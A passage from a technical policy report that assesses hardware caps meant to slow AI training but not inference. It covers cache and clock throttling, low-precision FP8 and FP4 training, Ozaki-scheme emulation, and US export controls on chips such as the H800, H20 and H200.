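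Ma and Forzani decided against limiting clock speeds because this also affects workloads too broadly. Slowing the on-chip network slowed prefill by 87%, more than any other cut did, but it also slowed decode by 59%. They still consider limiting clock speeds a possible, though imprecise, control because chips can already change their clock speeds to save power. They did not report results for slowing the cores' clock, which is the most obvious way to lower a chip's FLOP/s.

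Six sample programs are a small test, and simulations by Pan and colleagues give some reason for caution. They compared a chip made of linked parts, which has to store some cached data twice, with a hypothetical single-piece chip that does not. The loss of usable cache slowed a graph-analysis program by 23% and ResNet-50, an image-recognition network, by 20.7%, but hardly slowed language models. A mild cut in cache size could therefore hurt some other users while barely slowing language models, and perhaps their training.

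### Limits fixed at manufacture

Simulations can help to choose a static cap, which needs no control channel. In *SPAD*, Zhang and colleagues simulated BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion weights, on versions of the H100 with different specifications. Halving the number of cores made decode for 64 users take 22% longer. Cutting memory bandwidth by 40%, to 2 TB/s, made prefill take 17% longer, and cutting it to 1.5 TB/s made prefill take 32% longer.

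A roofline calculation for the large matrix multiplications predicts no slowdown in prefill at those bandwidths. Most of the extra time came from smaller steps that training also includes, such as rescaling the model's intermediate results.

They also designed two chips on paper, one for each stage of inference:

| | H100 | Decode chip | Prefill chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak 16-bit speed | 990 TFLOP/s | 540 TFLOP/s | 1,920 TFLOP/s |
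| Memory bandwidth | 3.35 TB/s | 3.35 TB/s | 2.05 TB/s |
| Decode performance | 100% | 97% | 80% |
| Prefill performance | 100% | 69% | 108% |
| Estimated hardware cost | 100% | 88% | 48% |

The decode chip nearly matches the H100 at decode and still reaches 69% of its prefill performance. The designers deliberately kept enough arithmetic capacity for operators to switch the chip to prefill when demand changed. A manufacturer with the same commercial aim would have little reason to make an inference chip that is bad at training. The prefill chip could appeal to someone who wants to train cheaply, since it has almost twice the H100's peak speed at about half the estimated cost, although it has less memory.

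Ning and Wentzlaff studied designs that comply with American export rules. The best designs outperformed a restricted chip by only 4% in prefill but by 27% in decode, probably because the rules restrict speed more than memory.

These rules have the side effect of making chips more expensive to manufacture, as Ning explained in a 2025 talk, *Designing Computer Systems under Sanctions and Sustainability*. One likely reason is that designers can meet the limit on performance per unit of chip area by making the chip larger. The rules also cover some consumer products and partly depend on whether a company markets a chip for data centres.

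Ning and Wentzlaff would rather define the limits by a chip's internal design. Regulators could then permit chips that suit games but are inherently poor at AI. The rules would also be more accurate, because chips with the same peak speed can differ widely in how well they run a language model. Adding design features to the measure narrowed this spread by a factor of up to 42.4. Their study again tested inference, so it does not establish which design features would limit training specifically.

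### How far prefill can stand in for training

Ma and Forzani ran no training kernels, so any conclusion about training has to come from its resemblance to prefill. The resemblance is close for matrix multiplication, which is the largest part of the work. For each matrix multiplication in the forward pass, the backward pass has two more, one to compute the gradients passed to the previous layer and one to compute the gradients of the weights. All three involve matrices of the same three sizes in different roles, so each takes the same number of FLOP and moves about the same amount of data. A smaller cache should therefore slow all of them about as much as it slows prefill.

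Training also includes steps that prefill does not, such as updating the weights and exchanging gradients between chips. Their speed depends mostly on main memory and the links between chips, so a smaller cache should slow them less. If matrix multiplications took up four fifths of a training run and became five times slower, while everything else stayed the same, the run would take 4.2 times as long.

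If that is right, cutting L2 cache size comes closer than capping FLOP/s to slowing training without slowing decode. The roofline estimate for a 70-billion-weight model is that an H20 takes almost six times as long as an H100 to decode for 128 users, about the same slowdown as in training. The cache cut slowed the simulated decode kernel by only 3% at the same batch size. Adding L2 latency would be useless for this purpose, because it slows decode and barely affects large matrix multiplications.

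An operator could reduce the effect of a smaller cache by training on fewer tokens per pass, but the chips would then have to read the weights more often, which also slows training. No one has measured whether the smaller cache or the extra reads would slow training more.

None of the throttles would slow training without also slowing prefill. If an H100 responded like the simulated A100, reading a 4,096-token prompt would take about three seconds instead of 0.6. Many chatbot users might put up with that, but a service that reads long documents would need up to five times as many chips for prefill. An operator with that many chips could also make up for the cut in training speed.

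A dynamic throttle could restore the full cache whenever the chip has a prompt to read (prefill). The switch takes microseconds and prefill takes a large fraction of a second, so honest users would hardly notice it. But an operator could also train during the periods when the full cache is available. If the rules allowed the full cache a tenth of the time, and training ran at a fifth of its normal speed the rest of the time, training would average 28% of normal speed.

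## Experiments on training with low-precision numbers

Slower arithmetic or a smaller cache would slow prefill as well as training. A cap on numerical precision would not slow the chip, but would depend on low-precision numbers disrupting training while still allowing a trained model to work.

Capping precision to hinder training fits how engineers used to build AI chips. In *Survey and Benchmarking of Machine Learning Accelerators*, Reuther, Michaleas and colleagues (2019) reported that training generally used number formats with more bits than inference did, and that chips designed for inference did not always train well. They considered four-bit integers too imprecise even for inference.

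### Why coarse numbers should harm training

Training makes many small changes to each weight, and a low-precision format can lose all of them. A common 8-bit format, E4M3, has one bit for the sign, four for the exponent and three for the fraction. Between 0.5 and 1, the values it can represent are 0.0625 apart. If a weight is 0.5 and an update adds 0.001, the chip rounds the result back to 0.5, because the next value it can store is 0.5625. Each further update of 0.001 is lost in the same way, so after 100 updates the weight is still 0.5 instead of 0.6.

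BF16 values are closer together, about 0.004 apart in this range, but the format would still lose an update of 0.001. FP32, the 32-bit format, would keep it.

A finished model's weights are rounded only once, and many of the rounding errors cancel out when the chip adds thousands of products. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) compares a finished model in BF16 with a version in NVFP4, Nvidia's 4-bit format. Both solved 52.2% of the problems in SWE-Bench Verified, a test of software repair. The NVFP4 version scored slightly lower on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions (75.4%, down from 76.5%), and on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work (22.1%, down from 24.4%).

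Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Precision* that rounding a trained model's numbers does more damage the longer the model has trained for its size. For some small models, extra training data eventually made the rounded version worse. A cap that forced inference into very short formats would therefore also make inference less accurate, mainly for small models with long training runs.

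### How developers keep the small updates

The simplest remedy is to keep two copies of each weight. The optimizer, the part of the training program that updates the weights, holds a master copy in FP32 and applies the updates to it. The chip makes an 8-bit copy of the master for the multiplications. In the example, the master moves from 0.5 to 0.501 and then 0.502. After 32 updates it is closer to 0.5625 than to 0.5, so the 8-bit copy changes to 0.5625.

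Short formats also cover a narrow range. The smallest positive number in the usual FP4 format is 0.5, and gradients are often far smaller. Programs therefore divide each block of numbers by a shared scaling factor before rounding, and store the factor with the block. If the largest number in a block is 0.03, dividing by a factor of 0.005 gives 6, the largest FP4 value. Another number in the block, 0.011, becomes 2.2 and is rounded to 2, which gives 0.010 when multiplied by the factor again.

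One unusually large number in a block forces a large shared scaling factor, which can make the other numbers in the block round to zero. Smaller blocks are therefore more accurate. In NVFP4, 16 numbers share an 8-bit factor, and each matrix also has an FP32 factor. MXFP4, an open industry format, uses blocks of 32, and its factors can only be powers of two. Nvidia's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) also uses the random Hadamard transform, a reversible step that spreads outliers over many numbers before rounding.

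Rounding to the nearest value can introduce a bias by pushing many numbers in the same direction. Stochastic rounding instead picks one of the two neighbouring values at random, favouring the closer one. It would round 0.501 to 0.5625 with 1.6% probability and to 0.5 otherwise. Over 100 updates, the weight would rise on average by 0.1, the correct total. *Efficient Quantization Training with Stochastic Rounding via Structured Subspace Randomness* (2026) explains that small updates survive "in expectation", although any single one may vanish.

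Nvidia's 12-billion-weight model needed stochastic rounding on its gradients to train properly. This rounding avoids bias but adds noise, which did more harm than good in the forward pass. *Quartet II* (2026) also treats unbiased gradients as crucial for long runs, and introduces a less noisy way to get them.

The last remedy is to add numbers in higher precision. Each number in the result of a matrix multiplication is the sum of thousands of products, and a running total with too few bits loses small additions, just as a weight with too few bits loses small updates. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), Nvidia's H800 chip kept only about 14 bits in the running totals of its 8-bit multiplications. In a test with 4,096 products per sum, the error reached almost 2%. DeepSeek's engineers moved the partial sums to the chip's ordinary FP32 circuits after every 128 products, which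 greatly improved accuracy without much loss of speed.

The H800's hardware accidentally limited precision by keeping totals in fewer bits than FP32, and DeepSeek worked around this in software. Nvidia's newer chips produce FP32 totals in hardware.

### What still needs more than 8 bits

To hinder training, a precision cap would have to block the operations that training still does in higher-precision formats. The table compares the precision choices in DeepSeek-V3 with those in Nvidia's FP4 method.

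| Operation or stored value | DeepSeek-V3 | Nvidia's FP4 method | Also part of inference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most matrix multiplications | FP8 | FP4 | Yes |
| Totals within those multiplications | FP32 | FP32 | Yes |
| A few sensitive layers, mostly the last ones | FP8 | BF16 or 8-bit | Yes |
| Attention, normalisation, embeddings, output layer | BF16 or FP32 | BF16 or FP32 | Yes |
| Master weights | FP32 | FP32 | No |
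| Accumulated weight gradients | FP32 | FP32 | No |
| The optimizer's running averages | BF16 | FP32 | No |

A cap on the first four rows would also affect inference, though inference may tolerate shorter formats in some of them. Only the last three rows apply only to training, and they involve very little arithmetic. Nvidia's 12-billion-weight model processed about 6 million tokens between updates. By the six-FLOP rule, that took about 36 million FLOP per weight, while the update itself takes perhaps 20. An operator could do the update very inefficiently, or on the ordinary processor beside the AI chip, without adding much arithmetic to the run, though moving the data to that processor would take some time.

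Developers can also use shorter formats for the values in those rows. The 2025 survey *Low-Precision Training of Large Language Models* describes FP8-LM, a method that cuts the memory for these values from 16 bytes per weight to 6. Sixteen bytes is enough for four FP32 numbers: a master weight, a gradient and two running averages. Six bytes allows an average of 12 bits per number.

### From 8-bit to 4-bit training runs

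Researchers usually measure the harm from low-precision formats by how much they raise the loss, a score for how badly a model predicts the next token. Before using FP8 for DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek trained two smaller models, with 16 billion and 230 billion weights (*Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, 2025), in both FP8 and BF16. The difference in loss between the two formats stayed below 0.25%, which DeepSeek considered within the normal variation between runs.

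The survey calls DeepSeek-V3 the first success of FP8 training at industrial scale, although Inflection AI had already trained a large model with 8-bit numbers. *To FP8 and Back Again* (2024) is more sceptical of earlier FP8 methods, taking DeepSeek's need for custom software as a sign that they had not been economically viable. It argues that new methods need careful comparison with BF16 across different models and settings.

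Nvidia then trained a 12-billion-weight model in four-bit precision. It scored 62.58% on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, compared with 62.62% for the same model trained in FP8. On coding tests it averaged 56.7%, almost three points lower than the FP8 model, though Nvidia suspects the gap may be noise.

In *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (2026), Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues combined the best parts of several FP4 methods, including the one from *Quartet II*, and narrowed the gap further. Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes the largest run, which trained a mixture-of-experts model with 550 billion weights, 55 billion of them active for each token.

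| Year | Model size (weights) | Training tokens | Format | Compared with | Loss gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 16 and 230 billion | About 1 trillion | FP8 | BF16 | Under 0.25% |
| 2025 | 12 billion | 10 trillion | NVFP4 | FP8 | Under 1%, rising to just over 1.5% at the end |
| 2025 | 8 billion | 1 trillion | NVFP4 | BF16 | About 1.5% |
| 2025 | 8 billion | 1 trillion | MXFP4 | BF16 | About 2.5% |
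| 2026 | 8 billion | 1 trillion | NVFP4 | BF16 | Under 1.2% |
| 2026 | 30 billion (3 billion active) | 1 trillion | NVFP4 | BF16 | Under 0.81% |
| 2026 | 550 billion (55 billion active) | 20 trillion | NVFP4 | BF16 continuations | Under 0.4% on average |

By the six-FLOP rule, training Nemotron 3 Ultra took about 6.6 × 10^24 FLOP, more than six times the limit in MIRI's draft treaty. Four-bit training is therefore possible at the scale the treaty is meant to prevent.

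The figure for Nemotron 3 Ultra is less direct than the others because Nvidia did not train a second 550-billion-weight model in BF16. Instead, it took copies of the partly trained model at 5, 10 and 16 trillion tokens, trained each for another 74 billion tokens in BF16, and compared their loss with that of the main run. A model trained in BF16 from the start might have beaten the main run by more. The main run also became unstable at one point, but switching to BF16 did not fix this, which suggests that FP4 was not the cause.

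None of these FP4 runs used four bits everywhere. Agrusa and colleagues kept the last 15% of the network in BF16. When they put every layer of the 8-billion-weight model into FP4, training went well for 300 billion tokens and then diverged (the loss rose instead of falling). They also found that the ranking of different methods did not settle until well past 150 billion tokens. A short experiment therefore cannot establish that a format is good enough for training, and a regulator could not rely on one to show that the format is safe to allow.

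A gap of 1% or 2% is small compared with the gain in speed. In Nvidia's tests, MXFP4 needed 36% more tokens than NVFP4 to reach the same loss. But both formats multiply matrices four times as fast as BF16 on Nvidia's GB200 chips and six times as fast on the GB300. Developers can also close most of the gap by switching to BF16 near the end of a run. A cap that removed the long formats would push operators towards formats they already want to use.

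Scher and Thiergart thought that within a year a verifier could start using precision as a sign of training, but they gave this method their lowest feasibility rating because training does not reliably need the longer formats. The 4-bit training runs since then strengthen that objection. They gave a medium rating to watching for changes to the weights in a chip's memory. Training changes the weights by definition, but they were unsure how anyone would monitor this.

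### Scaling laws for precision

Scaling laws are formulas that predict a model's loss from its size and training data. Kumar and colleagues added precision to one of them, based on 465 training runs. They found that short formats make a model behave as if it had fewer weights:

N_eff = N × (1 − e^(−P_w/γ_w)) × (1 − e^(−P_a/γ_a)) × (1 − e^(−P_kv/γ_kv))

Here N is the actual number of weights, and N_eff is the effective number. The three values of P are the bits used for the weights, for the intermediate results (activations) and for the KV cache. Each γ is a constant, fitted to the experiments, for how sensitive that part of the model is to rounding. With many bits, each bracket is close to 1 and nothing is lost. With few bits, the brackets shrink and multiply together. The effective size then goes into an ordinary scaling law:

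loss = A × N_eff^(−α) + B × D^(−β) + E

D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are fitted constants.

If this law holds, an operator can make up for a precision cap by training a larger model. If a short format halves a model's effective size, doubling the number of weights would restore it but also double the FLOP per token. If the chip is also twice as fast in that format, the run takes no longer than before. The larger model would take more compute to run after training. Kumar and colleagues conclude that training in 16 bits and training below four bits may both be wasteful.

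Their experiments were small, with at most 1.7 billion weights and 26 billion tokens, and they applied the rounding only in the forward pass. *Scaling Laws for Floating Point Quantization Training* (2025) found that the law fitted badly for short floating-point formats, the kind used in the runs above. It also found that low-precision training has a limit beyond which more data makes the model worse. A low limit would help a regulator, but larger models, more bits and smaller blocks all raise it. Nvidia trained its 12-billion-weight model on more than 800 tokens per weight, and the loss was still close to that of the 8-bit version.

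Other results suggest there is no sharp cutoff at four bits. *QuEST* (2025) reports stable training with weights and activations of only one bit, though four bits gave the best accuracy for a given model size in memory. *Where, When, and How Many Bits?* (2026), a theoretical study of stochastic rounding, finds that low precision can make a model's error fall more slowly as computing grows, without necessarily setting a minimum error. The size of the slowdown depends on where in the calculation the rounding happens.

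### Building long numbers out of short ones

A chip can also reproduce a long format by combining several operations in a shorter one, as in long multiplication, where 37 × 24 is the sum of 30 × 20, 30 × 4, 7 × 20 and 7 × 4. Split-BF16 methods do this in binary. An FP32 number has 24 significant bits and a BF16 number has 8, so three BF16 pieces can hold one FP32 number. Multiplying two such numbers takes nine BF16 multiplications, or six if the program skips the three smallest, so the method runs at a sixth of the chip's BF16 speed at best. That can still be faster than the chip's own FP32 circuits. *DGEMM without FP64 Arithmetic* (2025) cites work by Ootomo and Yokota, who in 2022 got FP32 accuracy from matrix units at more than the theoretical peak speed for FP32.

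The Ozaki scheme goes further and reproduces FP64 matrix multiplication using low-precision arithmetic. The first version cuts each number into slices and multiplies the slices. With 8-bit integers, it needs seven or eight slices per number and therefore dozens of multiplications.

The second version uses remainders instead. To multiply 7 by 8, a program could work out only that the answer leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 9 and 1 when divided by 11. The only number below 99 with those remainders is 56. In the same way, the program does one 8-bit matrix multiplication for each of about 16 divisors and reconstructs the full answer from the remainders.

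In *FP64 Performance and the Limits of Ozaki Emulation on HPC Systems* (2026), Świrydowicz, Malaya and colleagues timed the second version on three chips. The table shows its speed with 8-bit integers and 16 divisors, as a multiple of the speed of each chip's own FP64 circuits.

| Width of the square matrices | AMD MI355X | Nvidia B200 | Nvidia GB300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.17 | 0.29 | 3.1 |
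| 4,096 | 1.01 | 2.1 | 6.9 |
| 16,384 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 8.1 |
| Chip's own FP64 speed at 16,384 (TFLOP/s) | 69 | 36 | 1.1 |

On small matrices, the splitting and reassembly make emulation much slower than the FP64 circuits on the first two chips. At a width of 384, it was about ten times slower on the MI355X and more than thirty times slower on the B200. On large matrices, emulation is faster than the FP64 circuits, especially on the GB300, which has very little FP64 hardware. A version using FP8 ran 58 times as fast as that chip's FP64 circuits. Emulation is still much slower than plain 8-bit arithmetic, reaching 131 TFLOP/s on the B200, about 1/34 of the chip's theoretical 8-bit peak. It also needs more memory, up to 3.1 times as much for the largest matrices.

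The FP4 experiments suggest that a chip whose matrix units accept only four-bit numbers might hinder training, because training diverged when every layer used them. But the Ozaki scheme, which emulates high-precision matrix multiplication on low-precision units, could weaken such a cap. *DGEMM with Ozaki Scheme I/II on FP4 Tensor Cores* (2026) uses the scheme to emulate FP64 on FP4 units, and training does not need that much precision.

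A rough estimate suggests that emulating BF16 with FP4 arithmetic would delay a training run only modestly. An FP4 number has two significant bits and a BF16 number has eight, so each BF16 number must be split into four pieces, and multiplying two BF16 numbers takes up to 16 FP4 multiplications. If 15% of the matrix work needs BF16, the run would take 3.25 times as long as it would entirely in FP4. The GB200 is four times as fast in FP4 as in BF16, so this is slightly quicker than ordinary BF16 training. On the B200, however, the Ozaki scheme achieved only about half of its theoretical speedup. With a similar overhead, the run would take about 40% longer than in BF16. The estimate is untested and leaves out attention. Inference would require the same extra work wherever it needs more than four bits.

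### Separating AI from scientific computing

A precision cap could instead be designed to hold back AI in general without holding back scientific computing. That would work only if simulations, which often need FP64, can do without the fast low-precision matrix units that AI relies on.

Świrydowicz and colleagues profiled 11 scientific applications and benchmarks and found that matrix multiplication dominated only one. The other ten depended mainly on memory bandwidth or on FP64 circuits for other kinds of calculation, so they would lose little if chips had no low-precision matrix units.

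The study was written by researchers at AMD, which plans to sell a chip with strong FP64 hardware, the MI430X, in 2027. They argue against a growing view that emulation can replace FP64 circuits, and cite a 2026 paper by Satoshi Matsuoka, *FP8 is all you need*, that defends it. If Matsuoka is right, scientific computing will depend on the same low-precision units as AI, and a cap on them would hurt both.

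Chipmakers are already reducing FP64 speed in some AI chips. Nvidia's B200 has a peak FP64 speed of 40 TFLOP/s, but its successor, the B300, has only 1.3 TFLOP/s. Nvidia's Rubin chip reaches 33 TFLOP/s with its FP64 circuits and 200 TFLOP/s when it emulates FP64 matrix multiplication on low-precision matrix units, so a cap on those units would remove most of its FP64 matrix speed. AMD's MI455X, built for AI, has 5 TFLOP/s. Świrydowicz and colleagues estimate that arithmetic speed would limit about 100 of the 131 program parts they measured on the MI455X, including many now limited by memory bandwidth. A regulator who wanted to protect scientific computing would have to make sure that someone still made chips suited to it.

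Such a cap would hinder some scientific work even on those chips. Researchers have begun to replace computationally intensive parts of simulations with neural networks, which need the same fast matrix arithmetic as other AI.

FP64 circuits can also train AI models. The MI355X has a peak FP64 speed of 78.6 TFLOP/s for matrix multiplication, about 1/64 of its FP8 speed but more than half of the H20's 16-bit speed. At 40% utilisation, 10,000 MI355Xs could train the 70-billion-weight example model in FP64 in about 232 days, compared with 123 on H20s. For an AI company, removing a chip's low-precision matrix units would therefore have the same effect as severely capping its speed.

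## Chips already sold with limits or built for inference

Since 2022, American export controls have served as an unplanned test of static caps. Nvidia has repeatedly sold Chinese customers chips weakened in one respect to comply with the rules, and some of those customers have published what they did with them. The controls are meant to hold back Chinese AI in general and are not designed to spare inference, but one of these chips, the H20, came close to what the cap proposals describe. Other companies have designed chips for inference without any rule requiring it, and those chips show how much training ability is lost when the maker isn't trying to remove it.

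### How the export rules score a chip

US export rules score a chip by its Total Processing Performance (TPP), which is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it operates on. The measure comes from *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), a rule issued by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. Companies had complained that the previous rule did not define an "operation". Chip makers' datasheets follow the convention that a multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations.

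An H100 does 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its score is 989 × 16 = 15,824. An H20 does 148 trillion, so its score is 148 × 16 = 2,368.

If the rule limited only 16-bit operations, a manufacturer could sell a chip that was slow with 16-bit numbers and very fast with 8-bit ones. Multiplying speed by bit length prevents this. The H100 does 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, and 1,979 × 8 gives the same score as its 16-bit speed does, apart from rounding. The rule also uses a chip's highest score in any format. Nvidia's GB300, for example, is six times as fast with 4-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so its 4-bit score is 50% higher and is the one that counts.

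The bit-length factor does less to limit what a buyer can achieve. An 8-bit operation counts half as much as a 16-bit one, but models trained mostly with 8-bit numbers are almost as good. In the earlier example, 10,000 H20s needed 123 days to train a 70-billion-weight model at their 16-bit speed. They would need about 62 days if all the arithmetic used 8-bit numbers, and chips with the same TPP built for 4-bit numbers could do it in 31. Real training runs would save less time because they keep some work in longer formats. Still, a fixed TPP limit becomes looser as developers learn to train with shorter numbers.

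### Weaker links: the A800 and H800

The first rule, from October 2022, required a licence for chips that reached a score of 4,800 and could also exchange at least 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) with other chips. Nvidia's A100 scored 4,992 and just met the second limit. Because the rule covered only chips that reached both limits, Nvidia could avoid it by reducing either property. It slowed the A100's links to other chips, kept its arithmetic speed the same, and sold the result as the A800. It did the same to the H100 to make the H800.

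| Chip | What Nvidia reduced for China | 16-bit speed (TFLOP/s) | TPP | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Links (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | Nothing | 312 | 4,992 | 2.0 | 600 |
| A800 | Links | 312 | 4,992 | 2.0 | 400 |
| H100 | Nothing | 989 | 15,824 | 3.35 | 900 |
| H800 | Links | 989 | 15,824 | 3.35 | 400 |
| H20 | Arithmetic | 148 | 2,368 | 4.0 | 900 |
| H200 | Nothing | 989 | 15,824 | 4.8 | 900 |

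The H800's slower links did not prevent large training runs. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, DeepSeek pretrained its model on 2,048 H800s, using 2.66 million chip-hours over about 54 days. By the six-FLOP rule, the chips averaged about 35% of their 16-bit peak, within the usual range for uncapped chips, although DeepSeek's use of 8-bit arithmetic helped raise that figure. Because the links were slow, DeepSeek's engineers set aside 20 of each chip's 132 cores to manage communication, which left fewer for computation. This is evidence only about a mild cap on links, because the H800 had no cap on arithmetic.

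The Bureau closed this route a year after the first rule. Its 2023 rule controls any data-centre chip with a TPP score of 4,800 or more, however slow its links. (In one answer in the preamble, the Bureau refers to keeping the link criterion, but the new thresholds depend only on TPP and chip area.) The rule also controls weaker chips that pack a lot of processing into a small area, so that buyers cannot get around the limit by combining many small, efficient chips.

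### Slower arithmetic: the H20

For its next China chip, the H20, Nvidia kept fast links and fast memory but removed most of the arithmetic speed. The H20's score of 2,368 is 1.3% below 2,400, where a lower tier of the 2023 controls begins. The chip has about 814 square millimetres of silicon, so it scores 2.9 points per square millimetre, below the 3.2 at which chips in this score range become subject to control. Nvidia thus designed the H20 to fall just below both thresholds.

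According to heise's *Nvidia faces billions in costs due to new US rules*, Chinese companies at first rejected Nvidia's export chips, then reportedly ordered more H20s in early 2025 to run DeepSeek's models. NVIDIA (2025) reported $4.6 billion of H20 sales in the quarter that ended in April. Verdict, citing Bloomberg, described the H20 as weaker than Nvidia's flagships for training but suitable for inference.

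The earlier server measurements fit that description. The H20 has about a seventh of the H100's arithmetic speed, but it ran DeepSeek-R1 at a quarter to a third of the H100's speed and should match it in small batches. This is roughly how a designer of a speed cap would want inference to perform.

The H20 can also be used to train models. Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024) report in *Whack-a-Chip* that the Chinese company Tencent published code for Hunyuan-Large, a large mixture-of-experts model, and stated in the accompanying README that it trained the model on H20s.

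They also tested how much the code alone could reveal. It uses a communication library that works only with Nvidia chips, a number format (BF16) that Nvidia introduced with the A100 generation, and a direct data-transfer method that Nvidia offers only on data-centre chips. These clues rule out most other hardware but do not distinguish an H20 from an A100 or an H100, so the case depends on Tencent's own statement. IFP was more cautious but reached a similar conclusion.

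IFP's estimate of fewer than 2,700 chips is based on another part of the export rules, which defines a supercomputer as a system that can do 100 petaFLOP/s with 64-bit numbers, or 200 with 32-bit numbers, within 41,600 cubic feet. Each H20 can do about 74 TFLOP/s with 32-bit numbers, so 2,700 of them would reach the 32-bit limit.

Gupta and colleagues conclude that hardware-based export controls are futile because better software can make up for weaker chips. Tencent used a mixture-of-experts design, 16-bit arithmetic, and a software library that splits a model's weights, gradients and optimizer data among many chips. But these methods also speed up training on H100s, so they reduce the hardware a given model requires without narrowing the gap between H100s and weaker chips. That reduction is a more serious problem for a treaty that forbids training above a certain level of capability than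 for export controls, which try to keep China behind and so depend on the gap.

They also make the feat look easier than it was by saying the H20 has three-quarters of the H100's performance, when its peak 16-bit speed is only 15% of the H100's.

### What training on slower chips costs

The extra cost of training on H20s depends on the chips' purchase or rental price. At Ant Group's hourly prices, the same amount of peak computing costs 38% more on H20s.

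The penalty appears larger when calculated from purchase prices. News reports have commonly put the H20 at $12,000 to $15,000 and the H100 at $25,000 to $30,000, so the H20 costs about half as much but does only 15% as much arithmetic per second. If each chip lasts four years, the 123-day run on 10,000 H20s uses up about $11 million of hardware, compared with about $3.5 million for the 18-day run on H100s. The H20s would also use about four times as much electricity, 12 gigawatt-hours instead of 3, which would add around $0.7 million at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. These figures leave out servers, networking, cooling and staff.

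Training on the slower chip therefore costs between 1.4 and 3.3 times as much, if both chips reach 40% of their peak speed. Careful engineering can lower the figure, and Ant Group estimated a saving. For a run six times the limit in MIRI's draft treaty, the higher estimate means about $8 million in extra hardware costs, which would not stop a government or a large company. The delay of more than three months might matter more to them.

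### Slower memory: the RTX Pro 6000D

On April 9, 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to export the H20 to China. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold chips and purchase commitments. According to the company's notice to investors, quoted by heise, the requirement also covers other chips that reach certain levels of "memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or a combination thereof". These properties had made the H20 useful. The quoted wording gives no number, and the government had informed Nvidia directly instead of first publishing a threshold.

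Press reports of a notice that Intel sent to Chinese customers gave limits of 1,400 GB/s for memory, 1,100 GB/s for input and output, and 1,700 GB/s for the two together. Nvidia's next product for China, the RTX Pro 6000D, had a reported memory bandwidth of 1,398 GB/s, just under the memory limit. It is a version of a workstation chip whose ordinary model has about 1,800 GB/s, and it uses graphics memory, which is slower and cheaper than the kind in the H20.

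Few companies bought the chip, so little is known about how well it would have trained or served large models. Press reports described weak demand, and in September 2025 Chinese regulators reportedly told large technology companies to stop ordering it. A limit of this kind would mainly slow decode.

The April restriction did not last. Fortune (2025) reported that in late July, as part of a truce in its trade war with China, the Trump administration signalled it might allow H20 sales again.

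### The H200 and the rules now in force

In December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 to China, and AMD its MI325X, in exchange for a 25% fee to the US government, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The H200 is much stronger than the chips allowed before. It does arithmetic as fast as the H100 and has faster memory, and Nvidia did not have to weaken it for sale to China.

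The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on January 15. A chip qualifies if its TPP is below 21,000 and its "total DRAM bandwidth" is below 6,500 GB/s. DRAM is the main memory in nearly all AI chips. A qualifying chip still needs a licence, but officials consider each application on its merits instead of presuming that they will refuse it.

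Both named chips fall within the limits. Introl's *BIS Reverses Course* calculates a processing score of 15,832 for the H200, which has 4,800 GB/s of memory bandwidth, and 20,800 for the MI325X, which has 6,000 GB/s. The MI325X is only 1% below the processing limit. The Bureau seems to have set these limits to fit existing chips.

A buyer of 10,000 H200s could finish the example training run in about 18 days, so these thresholds do not protect against training. The Bureau clearly expects buyers to train on the chips, because it requires cloud companies that receive them to promise that, without authorisation, they will share model weights trained on the chips only with users already named on the licence. The other conditions limit exports of a chip to China, measured in total TPP, to half of what the maker has shipped to American customers, and bar military users from access.

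The same document sets out a procedure for checking that a chip obeys its limits, which a system of static caps would need. Before export, an American laboratory with no financial stake in the sale must test a sample from each shipment. It must confirm that the chips' processing performance, memory bandwidth, link speed and memory capacity do not exceed the figures in the application. The exporter must also state the chip's peak power draw and explain any change in its specifications since launch. Because the laboratory tests the chips before export, it would not detect changes that a buyer made later.

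The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that the head of the Bureau has since pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster.

The most recent change, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on November 19 and deals with computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that gives significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. It also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the government sees a high risk that chips will be passed on. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt from this second requirement if the exporter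 reports the shipments.

"Significant" means a combined TPP above 12 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Data centres networked to work as a unit count together. The limit equals about 760 H100s, which at 40% utilisation would reach the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP in 39 days. A company could therefore follow the export rule and still do a training run the treaty would prohibit. The treaty's threshold for continuous monitoring is far lower, at 16 H100s.

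The November rule exempts one kind of work, commercial recommender systems such as those of online shops and social media. The exemption depends on what customers do with the chips, which the data centre has to investigate. After four years of adjusting the limits, the American government still has no hardware threshold that permits inference and excludes training.

### Smuggled, stockpiled and rented chips

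Chinese companies' results are an imperfect guide to what capped chips can do, because many of them also had access to uncapped chips. Before the controls, DeepSeek's parent company had built a cluster of about 10,000 A100s, where its engineers could gain experience and test ideas. Tencent's published code for one image model refers to the A100, and a research team linked to the company used eight H100s for a video-game model in 2024, according to Gupta and colleagues.

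They list several ways Chinese companies obtained such chips: buying large stocks before restrictions took effect, using black markets, and using subsidiaries that were not on American blacklists. The problem has continued. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) mentions reports of $12 billion in deals between Nvidia and the company Megaspeed, and says some of the chips may have gone to China.

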